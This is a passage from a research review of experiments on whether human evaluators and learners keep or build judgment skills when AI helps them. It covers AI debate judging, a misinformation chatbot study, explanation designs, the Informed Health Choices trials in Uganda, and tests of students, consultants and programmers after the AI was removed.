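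The accuracy figures from the earlier study don't show its judges' overconfidence. Judges gave probabilities, and their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who stopped at once would score −1 after giving the right answer 50%, and about −4.3 after giving it 5%. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates but −1.24 in human consultancies, so in consultancies they would have scored better by answering 50% at once, even though they were right 74% of the time. The penalty for extra rounds explains part of the low consultancy score, and overconfidence explains much of the rest.

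Both studies used judges with no opinion about the answer and a source text that settled it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) instead asked people to judge claims about COVID-19, on which many already had views. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% before a debate between AI systems to 70.1% after it. With a single AI consultant, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people whose prior beliefs were mainstream, the consultant lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. These changes occurred within one session and concerned the claim being discussed, so they don't show that anyone would judge the next claim better on their own.

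### Whether the judges learned anything

Michael and colleagues gave their judges nearly ideal conditions for learning. Judges saw the right answer after every debate, and the group met regularly to go over sessions that had gone wrong. The meetings produced enough advice for a short course. For example, judges learned to present a consultant with the case for the other answer and see how well the consultant rebutted it, and to ask for a longer version of a suspicious quotation.

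The paper doesn't report whether accuracy rose over the seven months of data collection. Consultancy and the AI debaters were introduced only towards the end, when judges already had plenty of practice with human debates, so the judges' relevant experience differed between conditions. Results varied between judges, and the top two were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged between them, but with 19 judges some of that could be luck.

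To limit learning, Khan and colleagues gave judges no feedback after the initial training, because judges who kept improving would have made debate and consultancy harder to compare. Judges who read finished debates were already right at least 86% of the time in the first trial, and about 88% in the final test, which began about six weeks later. Their accuracy improved little, although the questions and the debaters changed between trials.

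Much of the judges' accuracy seems to have come from the debaters' skill. The same human judges were noticeably less accurate with two weaker AI debaters. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations, which recalls the Google DeepMind finding that showing evidence alone can be safer than showing reasoning.

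The causes of judges' errors suggest how much training could improve their accuracy. In Khan and colleagues' debates, judges were wrong 12% of the time. An honest debater's poor choice of quotations contributed to 67% of these errors, and a judge's inattention to 25%. Eliminating every error involving inattention would therefore raise accuracy only from 88% to about 91%. Pooling the verdicts of six judges, weighted by confidence, raised it as high as 98%. In Michael and colleagues' debates, inattention contributed to 38% of errors, so eliminating those would raise accuracy from 84% to about 90%. Another 33% of errors involved judges who stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds. Requiring one more round could prevent many of those errors without any training.

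The experiments also can't test learning in the most obvious way, by removing the debaters, because a judge who hasn't read the story could then only guess, however skilled they had become. A fair test would be to give half the judges feedback on practice debates, then have all the judges assess new debaters on new stories without feedback. Michael and colleagues recommend calibration training and continuous feedback for future judges, which would be a natural opportunity to run such a test.

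### AI models standing in for people

Human judges are slow and expensive, so many newer debate experiments use a weaker AI model instead. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) did this with programming and logic problems in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One strong model proposed a solution, another acted as critic by agreeing or disagreeing with reasons, and a weaker model gave the verdict. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic had no hidden information to reveal.

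Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong solutions, and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of summarising them. In the two pairings where it didn't help, judges checked much less after receiving a critique. The researchers treat these conditions as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added almost nothing.

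The second condition is relevant to human evaluators because a course could try to teach them to check claims before accepting them. But the experiment can't show that people would learn this habit, or that they have the same failing.

Human and AI judges behaved differently in Khan and colleagues' study. Debate beat consultancy by 10 points with human judges and by 22 points with AI judges, mainly because the AI judges did so badly in consultancy. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said the AI judge in that study believed the consultant about 90% of the time. He and his colleagues later trained a better-calibrated AI judge, and stronger debaters still led it to more accurate verdicts. AI judges also favoured longer arguments and sometimes changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. They tended to be overconfident in debates where people were underconfident.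 Two debaters that AI judges rated far apart did about equally well with people, which suggests people and AI models find different things persuasive.

AI judges can also improve with training, but how they improve is a poor guide to teaching people. Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on several hundred debates, and it became more accurate when trained to give only the letter of the correct answer, but less accurate when trained to imitate human judges' written reasoning. This is weak evidence that people would learn best from correct answers without explanations. Tests with an AI judge can show whether a debate contains enough information for some judge to find the truth, but not how a person's judgment changes after a hundred debates.

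Michael also reported that researchers at DeepMind had found no benefit from debate on several tasks where a weaker model judged and there was no text to quote. He concluded that AI models aren't yet very good at debating or judging, and that making debate work would probably take many human judges and about as much investment as companies put into RLHF. If so, a large group of people would be judging debates every day, and finding out whether their judging improves would require little more than recording their verdicts on questions with known answers.

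## News readers coached by a chatbot

The debate experiments left open whether judges improve with practice. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, followed the same people for a month to see whether talking to a chatbot made them better at spotting fake news. The chatbot greatly improved their judgments of the stories they discussed with it. The participants got no better at judging stories without it, and may have got worse.

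### The month-long study

The researchers, at the MIT Media Lab, recruited people in the US and UK through Prolific for three 40-minute sessions, two weeks apart. Each news item was a picture with a headline, either real or made by AI. In each session, participants:

1. judged four items alone, two real and two fake
2. discussed each of those items with a chatbot for up to nine exchanges, then judged it again
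3. judged four new items alone.

The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and could search the web. The researchers told it to persuade people of the right answer, following earlier research in which conversations with AI had weakened belief in conspiracy theories. They began with 55 items and removed the six that the chatbot misclassified, so it had correctly classified every item that people saw.

People who were wrong at first changed their answer in 81% of conversations, and people who were right kept theirs in 99%. Those rates imply that accuracy rose from about 73% to about 94%.

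| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same items, after discussion compared with before (average of three sessions) | +21.3 points |
| New items judged alone just after using the chatbot, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 points |
| Items judged alone at the start of the session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 points (could be chance) |

The paper's abstract gives the first two figures as 21% and 15.3%, but they are percentage points. If someone starts at 70% accuracy, a fall of 15.3 points leaves them at 54.7%, barely better than guessing, while a fall of 15.3% leaves them at 59.3%. With four new items per session, the fall amounts to about six extra mistakes per session for every ten people. Nearly all of the decline was on fake items, where accuracy fell by about 26 points over the month.

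### How far to trust the decline

The researchers had no comparison group that judged news for a month without a chatbot. People judged the new items last, after four conversations, so by the third session they may have been tired or bored. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue could explain part of the decline.

Judgments from the start of each session are a better measure of lasting skill, because participants had not used the study's chatbot for two weeks. Their accuracy was 3.4 points above its starting level in week 2 and 6.8 points below it in week 4. The 95% confidence interval for the week-4 change runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so a large improvement is unlikely, but the decline could be due to chance.

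It is also unclear whether using the chatbot made people worse within a session. Accuracy fell every two weeks by 7.7 points on items judged after the conversations and by 3.5 points on items judged before them. A rough calculation from the reported standard errors suggests that the difference between these declines could easily be due to chance.

Differences in difficulty between items could also produce a decline. There were only 49 items, and the researchers don't report checking whether the last session's items were as hard as the first's. If each person received a random selection, easy and hard items should roughly balance across sessions. But if many people saw the same few fakes in week 4, a couple of unusually convincing ones could lower the average, which would also explain why accuracy on real news held steady. Giving half the participants the sets in reverse order would have controlled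 for this.

Dropout is less of a problem for this result. Of the 105 people who began, 28 left, and the researchers excluded another ten for failing attention checks. They compared the same 67 people in every session, so the best readers leaving can't have lowered the average. But the losses make it harder to know how typical those 67 people were.

The evidence therefore supports a lack of improvement better than it supports the paper's suggestion that AI may "degrade long-term misinformation detection abilities". The study also cannot show whether people became better or worse at catching the chatbot's errors, because the researchers had removed the items it got wrong.

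### Why the conversations may not have taught much

A conversation can correct someone's view of one story without helping them judge the next. In one example from the paper, a participant correctly doubted an item about the World Economic Forum. The chatbot described what the Forum does, who founded it and what it has achieved, and the participant became more confident that the item was fake. They never discussed how to recognise an invented headline or an AI-made picture.

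The chatbot also relied on web search, which people couldn't use in the test. In a small pilot, GPT-4o classified every item correctly when it could search the web for the headline. Without search, it got only 43% right from the headline and picture, and declined to answer about a fifth of the time. One participant credited the chatbot with teaching them to cross-reference credible sources, which is good advice but of little help to someone who has only a headline and a picture.

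Some participants seem to have left the checking to the chatbot. One wrote in week 4 that the chatbot had compared the sources for them, "so I was fairly passive in this process". The share of participants' messages agreeing with the chatbot rose from 21% to 28.5% over the month, although the researchers measured agreement by counting words such as "yes" and "okay".

People judged fakes more accurately on their own if the chatbot had asked them guiding questions, although their accuracy during the conversation was slightly worse. This would fit the idea that people learn by doing some of the work themselves. But the link with unassisted accuracy was barely significant, and the researchers had examined 21 kinds of conversational move. Guiding questions were even more strongly linked to accuracy before the conversations, so the chatbot may have asked more of them when talking to people who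 were already good at spotting fakes.

### Explanations that people have to use

Experiments that control what the AI shows people give firmer evidence. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up in three questions about different meals. Participants answered the first question alone, received some kind of help with the second, and answered the third alone.

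Three experiments tested different forms of help from a simulated AI. Every participant also received two other kinds of feedback on some facts, either "Correct" or "Not quite" alone, or the same words followed by an explanation. The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that people achieved:

**Learning = (later accuracy − earlier accuracy) ÷ (1 − earlier accuracy)**

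Someone whose accuracy rises from 50% to 65% has achieved 30% of the possible improvement. For people who got worse, the researchers instead divided the drop by their earlier accuracy.

| Help from the AI | Learning with the AI | Learning from "Correct" or "Not quite" | Learning from feedback with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 20.6% | 18.9% | 32.5% |
| The same, shown after people gave their own answer | 12.1% | 15.7% | 35.4% |
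| Explanation without a recommendation | 34.2% | 13.8% | 32.0% |

When the AI recommended an answer, people showed no detectable learning from its explanation, even if they had first chosen their own answer. When it gave only the explanation, they had to work out which meal it supported, and they learned as much as they did from feedback with an explanation. A repeat of the third experiment with new participants gave the same result. All three forms of help improved people's choices while people had access to the help, so measuring only their accuracy during that time would have missed the difference in learning.

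These were small facts, and people needed them again within minutes. The simulated AI was always right, and the researchers tested its three designs in separate experiments instead of randomly assigning people to them. Still, the pattern matches the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, in which raters did best when they saw the AI's evidence without its verdict. Leaving out the verdict may limit over-reliance and make people use the evidence.

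But a recommendation doesn't always prevent learning. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had 628 people choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Many people would suggest resistance training, but the AI recommends pilates. An ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of pilates, while a contrastive one compares it with resistance training, which may build more muscle but does less for flexibility.

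To produce contrastive explanations, the researchers:

1. used a model of an expert's choices to find the best exercise
2. used a second model, trained on laypeople's unaided choices, to predict the likeliest wrong answer
3. compared the two exercises on intensity, goals and the character's preferences
4. had GPT-4 write an explanation that covered only the differences.

Participants answered five questions alone, 14 with their assigned form of help, and five more alone. Adjusted for scores on the first five, accuracy on the last five was 47% for people who had received contrastive explanations, 39% for those who had received ordinary ones, and 32% for those who never had AI help. The difference between contrastive and ordinary explanations was statistically significant. When the explanation compared the AI's choice with a randomly chosen exercise instead of a likely mistake, accuracy was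 six points lower, at 41%, but that difference could be due to chance.

The comparison with the group that had no AI is less reliable. The researchers excluded people in the AI groups who scored below 20% or kept choosing the same exercise, but apparently didn't apply this rule to the group without AI. This would make AI help look better than it was, but shouldn't much affect the comparison between the two kinds of explanation.

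Better teaching did not help people catch the AI's errors while they were using it. The simulated AI was wrong on four of the 14 questions, and people followed its wrong suggestion 58% of the time with either kind of explanation. On those questions, people with AI help were right 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people working alone. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the contrastive explanations failed to help because they compared the AI's wrong answer with an even worse one. An evaluator could therefore finish such training with better independent judgment and still over-rely on the AI when using it.

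How competent participants felt did not correlate with how much they had learned, which supports Kahneman and Klein's warning about confidence. Like Gajos and Mamykina, the researchers measured learning only within a single session.

### A theory of learning by checking

*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, October 2026) proposed a mathematical model of why accurate assistance might teach so little. It builds partly on a school mathematics experiment in which practising with a chatbot that gave answers harmed students' later unassisted performance, while practising with one that gave hints largely avoided the harm. The theory covers practice in which people judge a claim against supplied evidence, with an AI's verdict available, and then read a correct explanation from another source.

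Its main claim is that people retain the checks they perform themselves. Suppose a claim says that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who don't exercise regularly, but the only trial studied trained athletes. The check here is to ask whether the people in the trial are the kind of people the claim is about. Asking this counts as a check even if the person gets the answer wrong, because the explanation then corrects them. Someone who copies the AI's correct verdict of "insufficient evidence" has not done the check, and learns much less from reading the explanation afterwards.

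People are less likely to check an assistant they believe to be reliable. In the theory, that belief combines what they were told with what they have seen:

**Perceived reliability = (κ × stated reliability + verdicts that proved right) ÷ (κ + verdicts seen)**

κ is the weight a person gives to the statement of how reliable the assistant is, measured in verdicts. If κ is 10, the statement counts as much as seeing ten of the assistant's verdicts. Suppose this person hears that an assistant is right 80% of the time and then sees 20 correct verdicts in a row. They now perceive the assistant's reliability as (10 × 0.8 + 20) ÷ 30, or about 93%.

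A second formula turns this belief into a chance of checking. With settings inside the ranges that Trattner tried, an average person checks with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(2 − 10*u*)), where *u* is 1 minus perceived reliability:

| What the person was told | Verdicts that proved right | Perceived reliability | Chance of checking the next claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant is always right | 20 of 20 | 100% | 12% |
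| It is right 80% of the time | 20 of 20 | 93% | 21% |
| It is right 80% of the time | 16 of 20 | 80% | 50% |

In this example, a person who thinks the assistant is never wrong checks about a quarter as often as someone who knows it makes mistakes, and so gets much less practice. Trattner uses the term "accuracy paradox" for the possibility that people may learn less from a more accurate assistant.

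Another way to get people to check is to set a task that they can't answer by copying. After the assistant says that the evidence on the sports drink is insufficient, the person has to choose which change to the trial would alter that conclusion:

- running it in adults who don't exercise regularly
- running it in younger trained athletes
- making it last ten weeks instead of eight
- measuring performance by cycling instead of running.

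Only the first would, and people can't tell this from the assistant's verdict. Anyone who answers seriously has to do the check, no matter how much they trust the assistant.

The theory's most distinctive prediction is therefore that warning people that an assistant sometimes errs should improve their later judgment if they can copy its verdicts, but make no difference if the task already requires the check. A rival theory holds that doubt also makes people check more carefully or pay more attention to the explanation, so the warning should help a little with both tasks.

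Trattner simulated people practicing on 24 claims over three weekly sessions, then taking an unassisted test 90 days later. In the baseline, people could copy an assistant they believed infallible. Requiring the check raised test accuracy by 5.8 points over that baseline. Using an assistant that made mistakes raised it by 3.6 points, and only telling people that the assistant made mistakes raised it by 2.4. All three gains are medians across 1,000 combinations of settings.

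The simulation is the only direct support for the theory, which no experiment has yet tested. Trattner programmed the simulated people to learn from checks, so the direction of each gain was built in, and its size depends on settings that were assumed, not measured. Trattner estimates that an experiment would need about 530 participants per group to show that a warning makes less than a two-point difference when the task requires a check.

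The theory only partly explains the results of existing experiments. It can explain why news readers learned little from a chatbot that was always right and whose verdicts they could copy. It can't explain a decline, because it doesn't model the loss of existing skills. It also has to account for Gajos and Mamykina's second experiment, in which people answered before seeing the AI's recommendation and explanation, and still didn't learn. Trattner answers that the theory applies only when the explanation comes from a source other than the AI and shows what the evidence supports. If so, people need reliable feedback in addition to making a check.

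If the theory is right, evaluators who train with a highly accurate AI will learn less from each hour of training as the AI improves, unless their trainers plant errors or set tasks they can't solve by copying the AI. A general warning probably won't be enough, since the Google DeepMind raters always saw a notice that the AI could be misleading and still over-relied on it. In Trattner's model, a vague warning works like a stated error rate that carries little weight, so its effect fades as people see the AI give correct answers.

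### Teaching rules in Uganda

Another way to avoid dependence on an AI is to teach people rules for judging claims without using AI. Two randomised trials in Uganda taught such rules for claims about medical treatments. Unlike the chatbot study, both included a comparison group and a test a year later.

In *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention*, Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 120 schools to teach a new course or carry on as usual. The course consisted of nine 80-minute lessons for children aged 10 to 12, with a comic-style textbook, activities and exercises. The children learned 12 rules, such as that personal experience is an unreliable basis for judging a treatment, that a fair comparison needs similar groups, and that small studies can be misleading. The test had two multiple-choice questions on each rule, and a child who guessed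 every answer would score 39% on average.

| | Schools with the course | Schools without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average score at the end of term | 62.4% | 43.1% |
| Average score a year later | 68.7% | 53.0% |
| Children with at least 20 of 24 right a year later | 28.9% | 4.9% |

Adjusted for differences between schools, the gap in average scores was 20.0 points at the end of term and 16.7 points a year later. It narrowed because the untaught children improved more, which the researchers couldn't explain. Both groups took the same test twice, so some of the improvement may have come from familiarity with it.

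Many children missed the second test. In schools with the course, 62% took it, compared with 45% in the others. Under the most pessimistic assumption the researchers tried about the missing children, the gap in test results shrinks to 6.4 points. They think a gap that small is unlikely because the children who missed the test were probably weaker. A later trial in Rwandan secondary schools had less dropout. *What is the effect of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention* reports that 50.5% of students who had taken ten 40-minute lessons passed a test a year later, compared with 19.5% of other students.

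The researchers also made a podcast for adults. In *Effects of the Informed Health Choices podcast*, Semakula, Nsangi and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 675 parents to hear either ordinary public health announcements or stories that explained nine rules, eight of which were also in the children's course. Research assistants visited each week and played two episodes. A year later, the podcast group scored 58.9% and the other group 52.6%, an adjusted difference of 6.7 points. The benefit was still measurable, but the podcast group's margin above chance had shrunk by 29% since the earlier test.

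Semakula and colleagues suggest that more active practice would slow the decline. The stronger results among the children are consistent with that, since the children did exercises while the parents mainly listened. But the children also had about 12 hours of lessons and differed from the parents in age and in how they took the test, so it is hard to say how much practice mattered.

The children's training showed some sign of transferring to a rule the course hadn't covered: a treatment and an outcome can go together without one causing the other. In the schools with the course, 36% of children got both test questions on this rule right, compared with 27% elsewhere. An evaluator would need to transfer the skill much further, because the test questions were written around particular rules, whereas an AI's answer can go wrong in ways no course has listed. Trattner's model doesn't explain how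 people recognise which rule applies to a new claim.

Training can also make people too suspicious. Trattner cites a media-literacy course that made people more sceptical of accurate and inaccurate cancer news alike.

Knowing the rules had less effect on what children did outside the test. When Nsangi and colleagues asked whether they had thought about the basis of the last treatment claim they heard, 54% of children from schools with the course said yes, compared with 49% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. An organisation that employs evaluators has an advantage because it can require them to record a specific check on every output.

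## Students, consultants and programmers tested after the AI was removed

The Ugandan courses taught people to judge claims without any AI. At school and at work, people now often learn while using an AI to get something else done. Several research teams have measured what people learn this way by giving a randomly chosen group an AI for a task, then testing everyone without it. Most of the tasks involve producing answers rather than judging an AI's, but the skills overlap. Someone who can't say why a program crashes will struggle to tell whether an AI has diagnosed the crash correctly.

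### School mathematics in Turkey

The best known of these experiments is the school trial that Trattner's Verification Learning Theory partly builds on. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes how nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised maths in three groups. One group used GPT Base, a version of GPT-4 that worked like the ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, a version that drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers (Knowledge at Wharton, *Without guardrails generative AI can harm education*). The third had only traditional resources such as textbooks. All the students then took an exam without AI.

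| | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Exam grades, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | about the same |

These are relative changes, not percentage points. Since no grade can exceed 100%, a 127% rise means that students without AI averaged at most about 44% in practice. Both chatbots raised practice grades substantially, but students who had used GPT Base did worse in the exam than those who had practised without AI. Students who had used GPT Tutor did not do measurably better in the exam, even though their practice grades were more than double those of students without AI.

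Bastani and colleagues concluded that students used GPT Base as a "crutch". PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that GPT Base's answers were right only 51% of the time, and that students copied the wrong ones without understanding them. So the harm could have come from missing practice or from studying bad solutions. The trial can't separate these explanations, because GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base both in withholding answers and in having the teachers' input. Later experiments found harm even when the AI's answers were correct, so bad solutions are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

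Signs of the same problem also appear outside experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analyses ten years of records from ALEKS, McGraw Hill's online maths platform. It concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and how much they learned from them. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because other things in schools changed over those years.

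### Consultants checking ChatGPT's statistics

*GenAI as an Exoskeleton* (Wiles, Krayer and colleagues) tested consultants at BCG, a management consulting firm, on data-science work outside their usual skills. Of the 986 consultants who were randomly assigned to work with or without ChatGPT, running GPT-4, 487 finished. The ChatGPT group first had 15 to 20 minutes of training in how to use it. The other group had similar training in using Google and websites such as Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Each person did two of three tasks, with up to 90 minutes for each. For comparison, 44 of the firm's data scientists did the tasks without AI.

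One task closely resembled an evaluator's job. Consultants read flawed statistical work of the kind an AI might produce, including a mistaken plan for predicting whether a couple would take out a mortgage. They had to correct the plan, interpret graphs of a model's errors and work out why a model was performing badly. Deferring to the AI would have been a poor strategy, because the researchers designed the questions so that ChatGPT would get them wrong on its own. They also told people not to paste the questions into ChatGPT.

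| Percentage points below the data scientists | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code to clean data | 63 | 14 |
| Checking and interpreting statistics | 32 | 12 |
| Predicting football results | 43 | 26 |

On the checking task, ChatGPT closed 20 points of the 32-point gap between consultants and data scientists. It raised scores by 31 points for people who had never coded and by about 16 for competent coders. The consultants used an AI to help them examine flawed work, which is closer to how CriticGPT was meant to help reviewers than showing fact-checkers an AI's verdict.

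The 20-point gain may not all come from access to ChatGPT, because the same people also received training in using it. GPT-4 Turbo graded the open-ended answers. A data scientist validated its grading, but it could still have favoured answers that consultants wrote with a closely related model.

Everyone then answered five technical questions without ChatGPT. The assisted consultants did no better overall than the others. They were about five points ahead on one question and eight behind on another, and both differences could be due to chance.

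The consultants who worked without ChatGPT don't seem to have learned much either, so this result doesn't show that ChatGPT prevented learning. In its account of the study, BCG reports that people who had done the coding task scored no higher on the final test than people who hadn't. Participants had only 90 minutes per task and didn't know they would be tested. The test was also a crude measure of learning. One of its five questions was to find the probability of three heads in three coin tosses, which 91% of the unassisted group got right, leaving little room for improvement. None involved finding mistakes in a flawed analysis, so it remains unknown whether the consultants who had checked statistics so well with ChatGPT were any better at checking them without it.

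### Programmers learning to find bugs

A smaller experiment came closer to testing that skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a package of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once, and gave them 35 minutes to write two short programs. Half could use an assistant built on GPT-4o, which saw their code and could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the ideas they had just used. The researchers focused on skills people need to supervise AI-written code, such as explaining what a piece of code does and diagnosing errors in it.

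Anthropic's summary of the study gives average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. Anthropic sells AI coding tools and supported the work through a fellowship. The paper reports a smaller gap of 4.15 marks out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in both accounts. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, which could be chance.

The gap was largest on questions about diagnosing errors, the skill a code reviewer most needs. A likely reason is that people without AI made more errors while programming and had to fix them on their own. But Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned to compare types of question, and each group had only 26 people, so this comparison needs repeating.

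They also watched recordings of the AI users' screens and sorted 24 of them by how they had used the assistant:

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
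| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions but ended up having it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, about the same as people without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. So people could apparently use the assistant without learning less. However, they chose how to use it, and those who asked good questions may have been stronger programmers to begin with.

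The people in the last row worked most like a reviewer who passes every check to an AI critic. They took the longest and scored the lowest, despite asking the assistant for help up to 15 times each. They may have learned little because the AI did their debugging, or kept asking because they were already struggling.

In the first two pilots of Shen and Tamkin's online experiment, between a quarter and a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and confirmed from screen recordings that people were complying. Studies that only ask people not to use AI may include some people in both groups who secretly used it.

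### Harm within minutes

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report three trials for which they recruited 1,222 people. Two trials used fraction problems and one used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, a US college admissions test. People in the AI group could consult GPT-5, which the researchers had given the right answers. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed GPT-5 without warning, and everyone got three more questions to work on alone. In the table, the share of wrong answers is what remains after subtracting the shares solved and skipped.

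| | Solved | Wrong | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fractions trial, after using AI | 57% | 23% | 20% |
| First fractions trial, no AI | 74% | 15% | 11% |
| Second fractions trial, after using AI | 71% | 19% | 10% |
| Second fractions trial, no AI | 77% | 16% | 7% |
| Reading trial, after using AI | 76% | 16% | 8% |
| Reading trial, no AI | 89% | 10% | 1% |

The first trial probably overestimated the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three practice problems, but people with AI could meet that minimum by copying its answers. This removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so more people with weak skills remained in the AI group. In the second trial, the researchers instead excluded people based on a short test given before the practice. The gap between the groups was six points, down from 17 in the first trial, but still statistically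 significant.

In each trial, about half of the gap came from skipped questions. The researchers paid participants the same regardless of their scores and told them there was no penalty for wrong answers. Some of the loss may therefore reflect less willingness to work rather than less ability, and an evaluator whose job depends on finishing the work might not give up so easily. The other half of the gap came from wrong answers, which may also reflect less effort.

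In the second trial, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They later solved 65% of the test problems, compared with 76% for those who had mainly asked for hints or clarification and 77% for people who never had access. These differences could partly reflect who was in each group, not just how they used the AI. The 37 people who had access but said they didn't use it solved 89%, although their practice was essentially the same as that of the group without access. Their 12-point lead over that group presumably reflects the kind of people who turn down help, or luck. All the groups had similar scores on the earlier test, but it had only three easy problems and could have missed real differences in ability.

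Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the effect might have faded within the hour. Ten minutes with a chatbot is also weak evidence about the effects of years of use. Still, the trials rule out wrong answers from the AI as the explanation for the Turkish result, because people did worse afterwards even though the AI had been given the correct solutions.

### Telling people how much they hand over

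Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, gave fraction problems to 704 adults in the UK in August 2026. The AI assistant only explained how to approach the problem unless someone explicitly asked it for the full answer. People did ten practice problems, saw the right answer after each, and then did six test problems without AI. The practice figures below leave out the first problem.

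| Condition | Practice problems right | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Test problems right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 68% | – | 65% |
| AI | 77% | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 79% | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points for working independently | 74% | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 78% | 10% | 64% |

The study found no statistically significant harm from AI access alone, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule harm out. After practising with the AI, people's odds of solving a test problem were 0.80 times those of people without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.42 to 1.51. That range includes both serious harm and clear benefit, and it is consistent with the six-point loss in Liu and colleagues' second trial.

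If the harm really was smaller, the most likely reason is that people had to ask for a full answer, and fewer than 40% of those with the plain assistant did. By contrast, Maier and colleagues note that most practice conversations with GPT Base in the Turkish trial included at least one request for a solution.

The feedback was a short message after every practice problem. It described how the person had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their own understanding. It didn't tell them to ask for less help. People who received it asked for fewer full answers, mainly because they were less likely to ask for another after taking one (56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without feedback).

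Together, the two groups with feedback got roughly 65% of the test problems right, against 60% in the two AI groups without it. The evidence for this gain is borderline, because it was statistically significant in the one-sided test that the researchers had registered in advance but would have narrowly missed significance in the more usual two-sided test. The gain only brought people back to the level of those who had practised without AI.

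People earned ten points for a right answer if they had asked the assistant for no more than guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the full answer. They consulted the assistant less, but didn't do better on the test. One possible reason is that the scheme made people wary of consulting the assistant at all, even for guidance, which didn't reduce their points. An organisation that wants to maintain its evaluators' skills may gain little by simply rewarding them for using AI less.

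### A supervised tutor in British classrooms

The strongest sign that AI can leave people better off comes from a trial by Google and Eedi, an online learning platform used in British schools. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, 2025) reports on 165 students aged 13 to 15 who did maths exercises on the platform. Students who got the first question of a unit wrong received either a prewritten hint or a chat with a tutor. The platform randomly chose whether the tutor was a person or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. A human tutor read each of LearnLM's messages and could rewrite it before the student saw it.

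| Share of students who answered correctly | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question, on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| The first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The first question of the next unit tested transfer to a new but closely related topic, because students answered it before getting any help. LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 points (95% credible interval −1.4 to +12.4), and the researchers put the probability that it was better at 93.6%. Its lead over the prewritten hints was much more certain. No group went without help, so the trial can't show how much students would have learned by just trying again. It also tested the AI only together with its supervisor.

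The supervisors in this trial also evaluated AI output, approving 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 draft messages unchanged. Three of the five interviewed said they had picked up teaching techniques from it. One had begun asking students what led them to their answer instead of working out the misconception for them. Reviewing good AI work might therefore help reviewers improve on the job without separate training. But the evidence is three people's impressions of their teaching, not of their ability to spot the AI's mistakes.

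The trial also doesn't show how well the supervising tutors caught errors. The researchers report five factual errors, or 0.1% of all messages, but they found these by having the tutors review the messages that tutors had changed. An error that a tutor had approved without noticing wouldn't be counted.

### Which designs protect learning

Whether the AI gives answers seems to matter less than whether people still do the part of the work that the later test requires. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to measure this directly. They had 124 people arrange six objects to satisfy a set of logical rules. During the middle part of the session, some could pay a small number of points to learn where one object belonged. The AI was always right. For each puzzle, the researchers calculated:

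**Solo share = time spent working before the first request for help ÷ total time on the puzzle**

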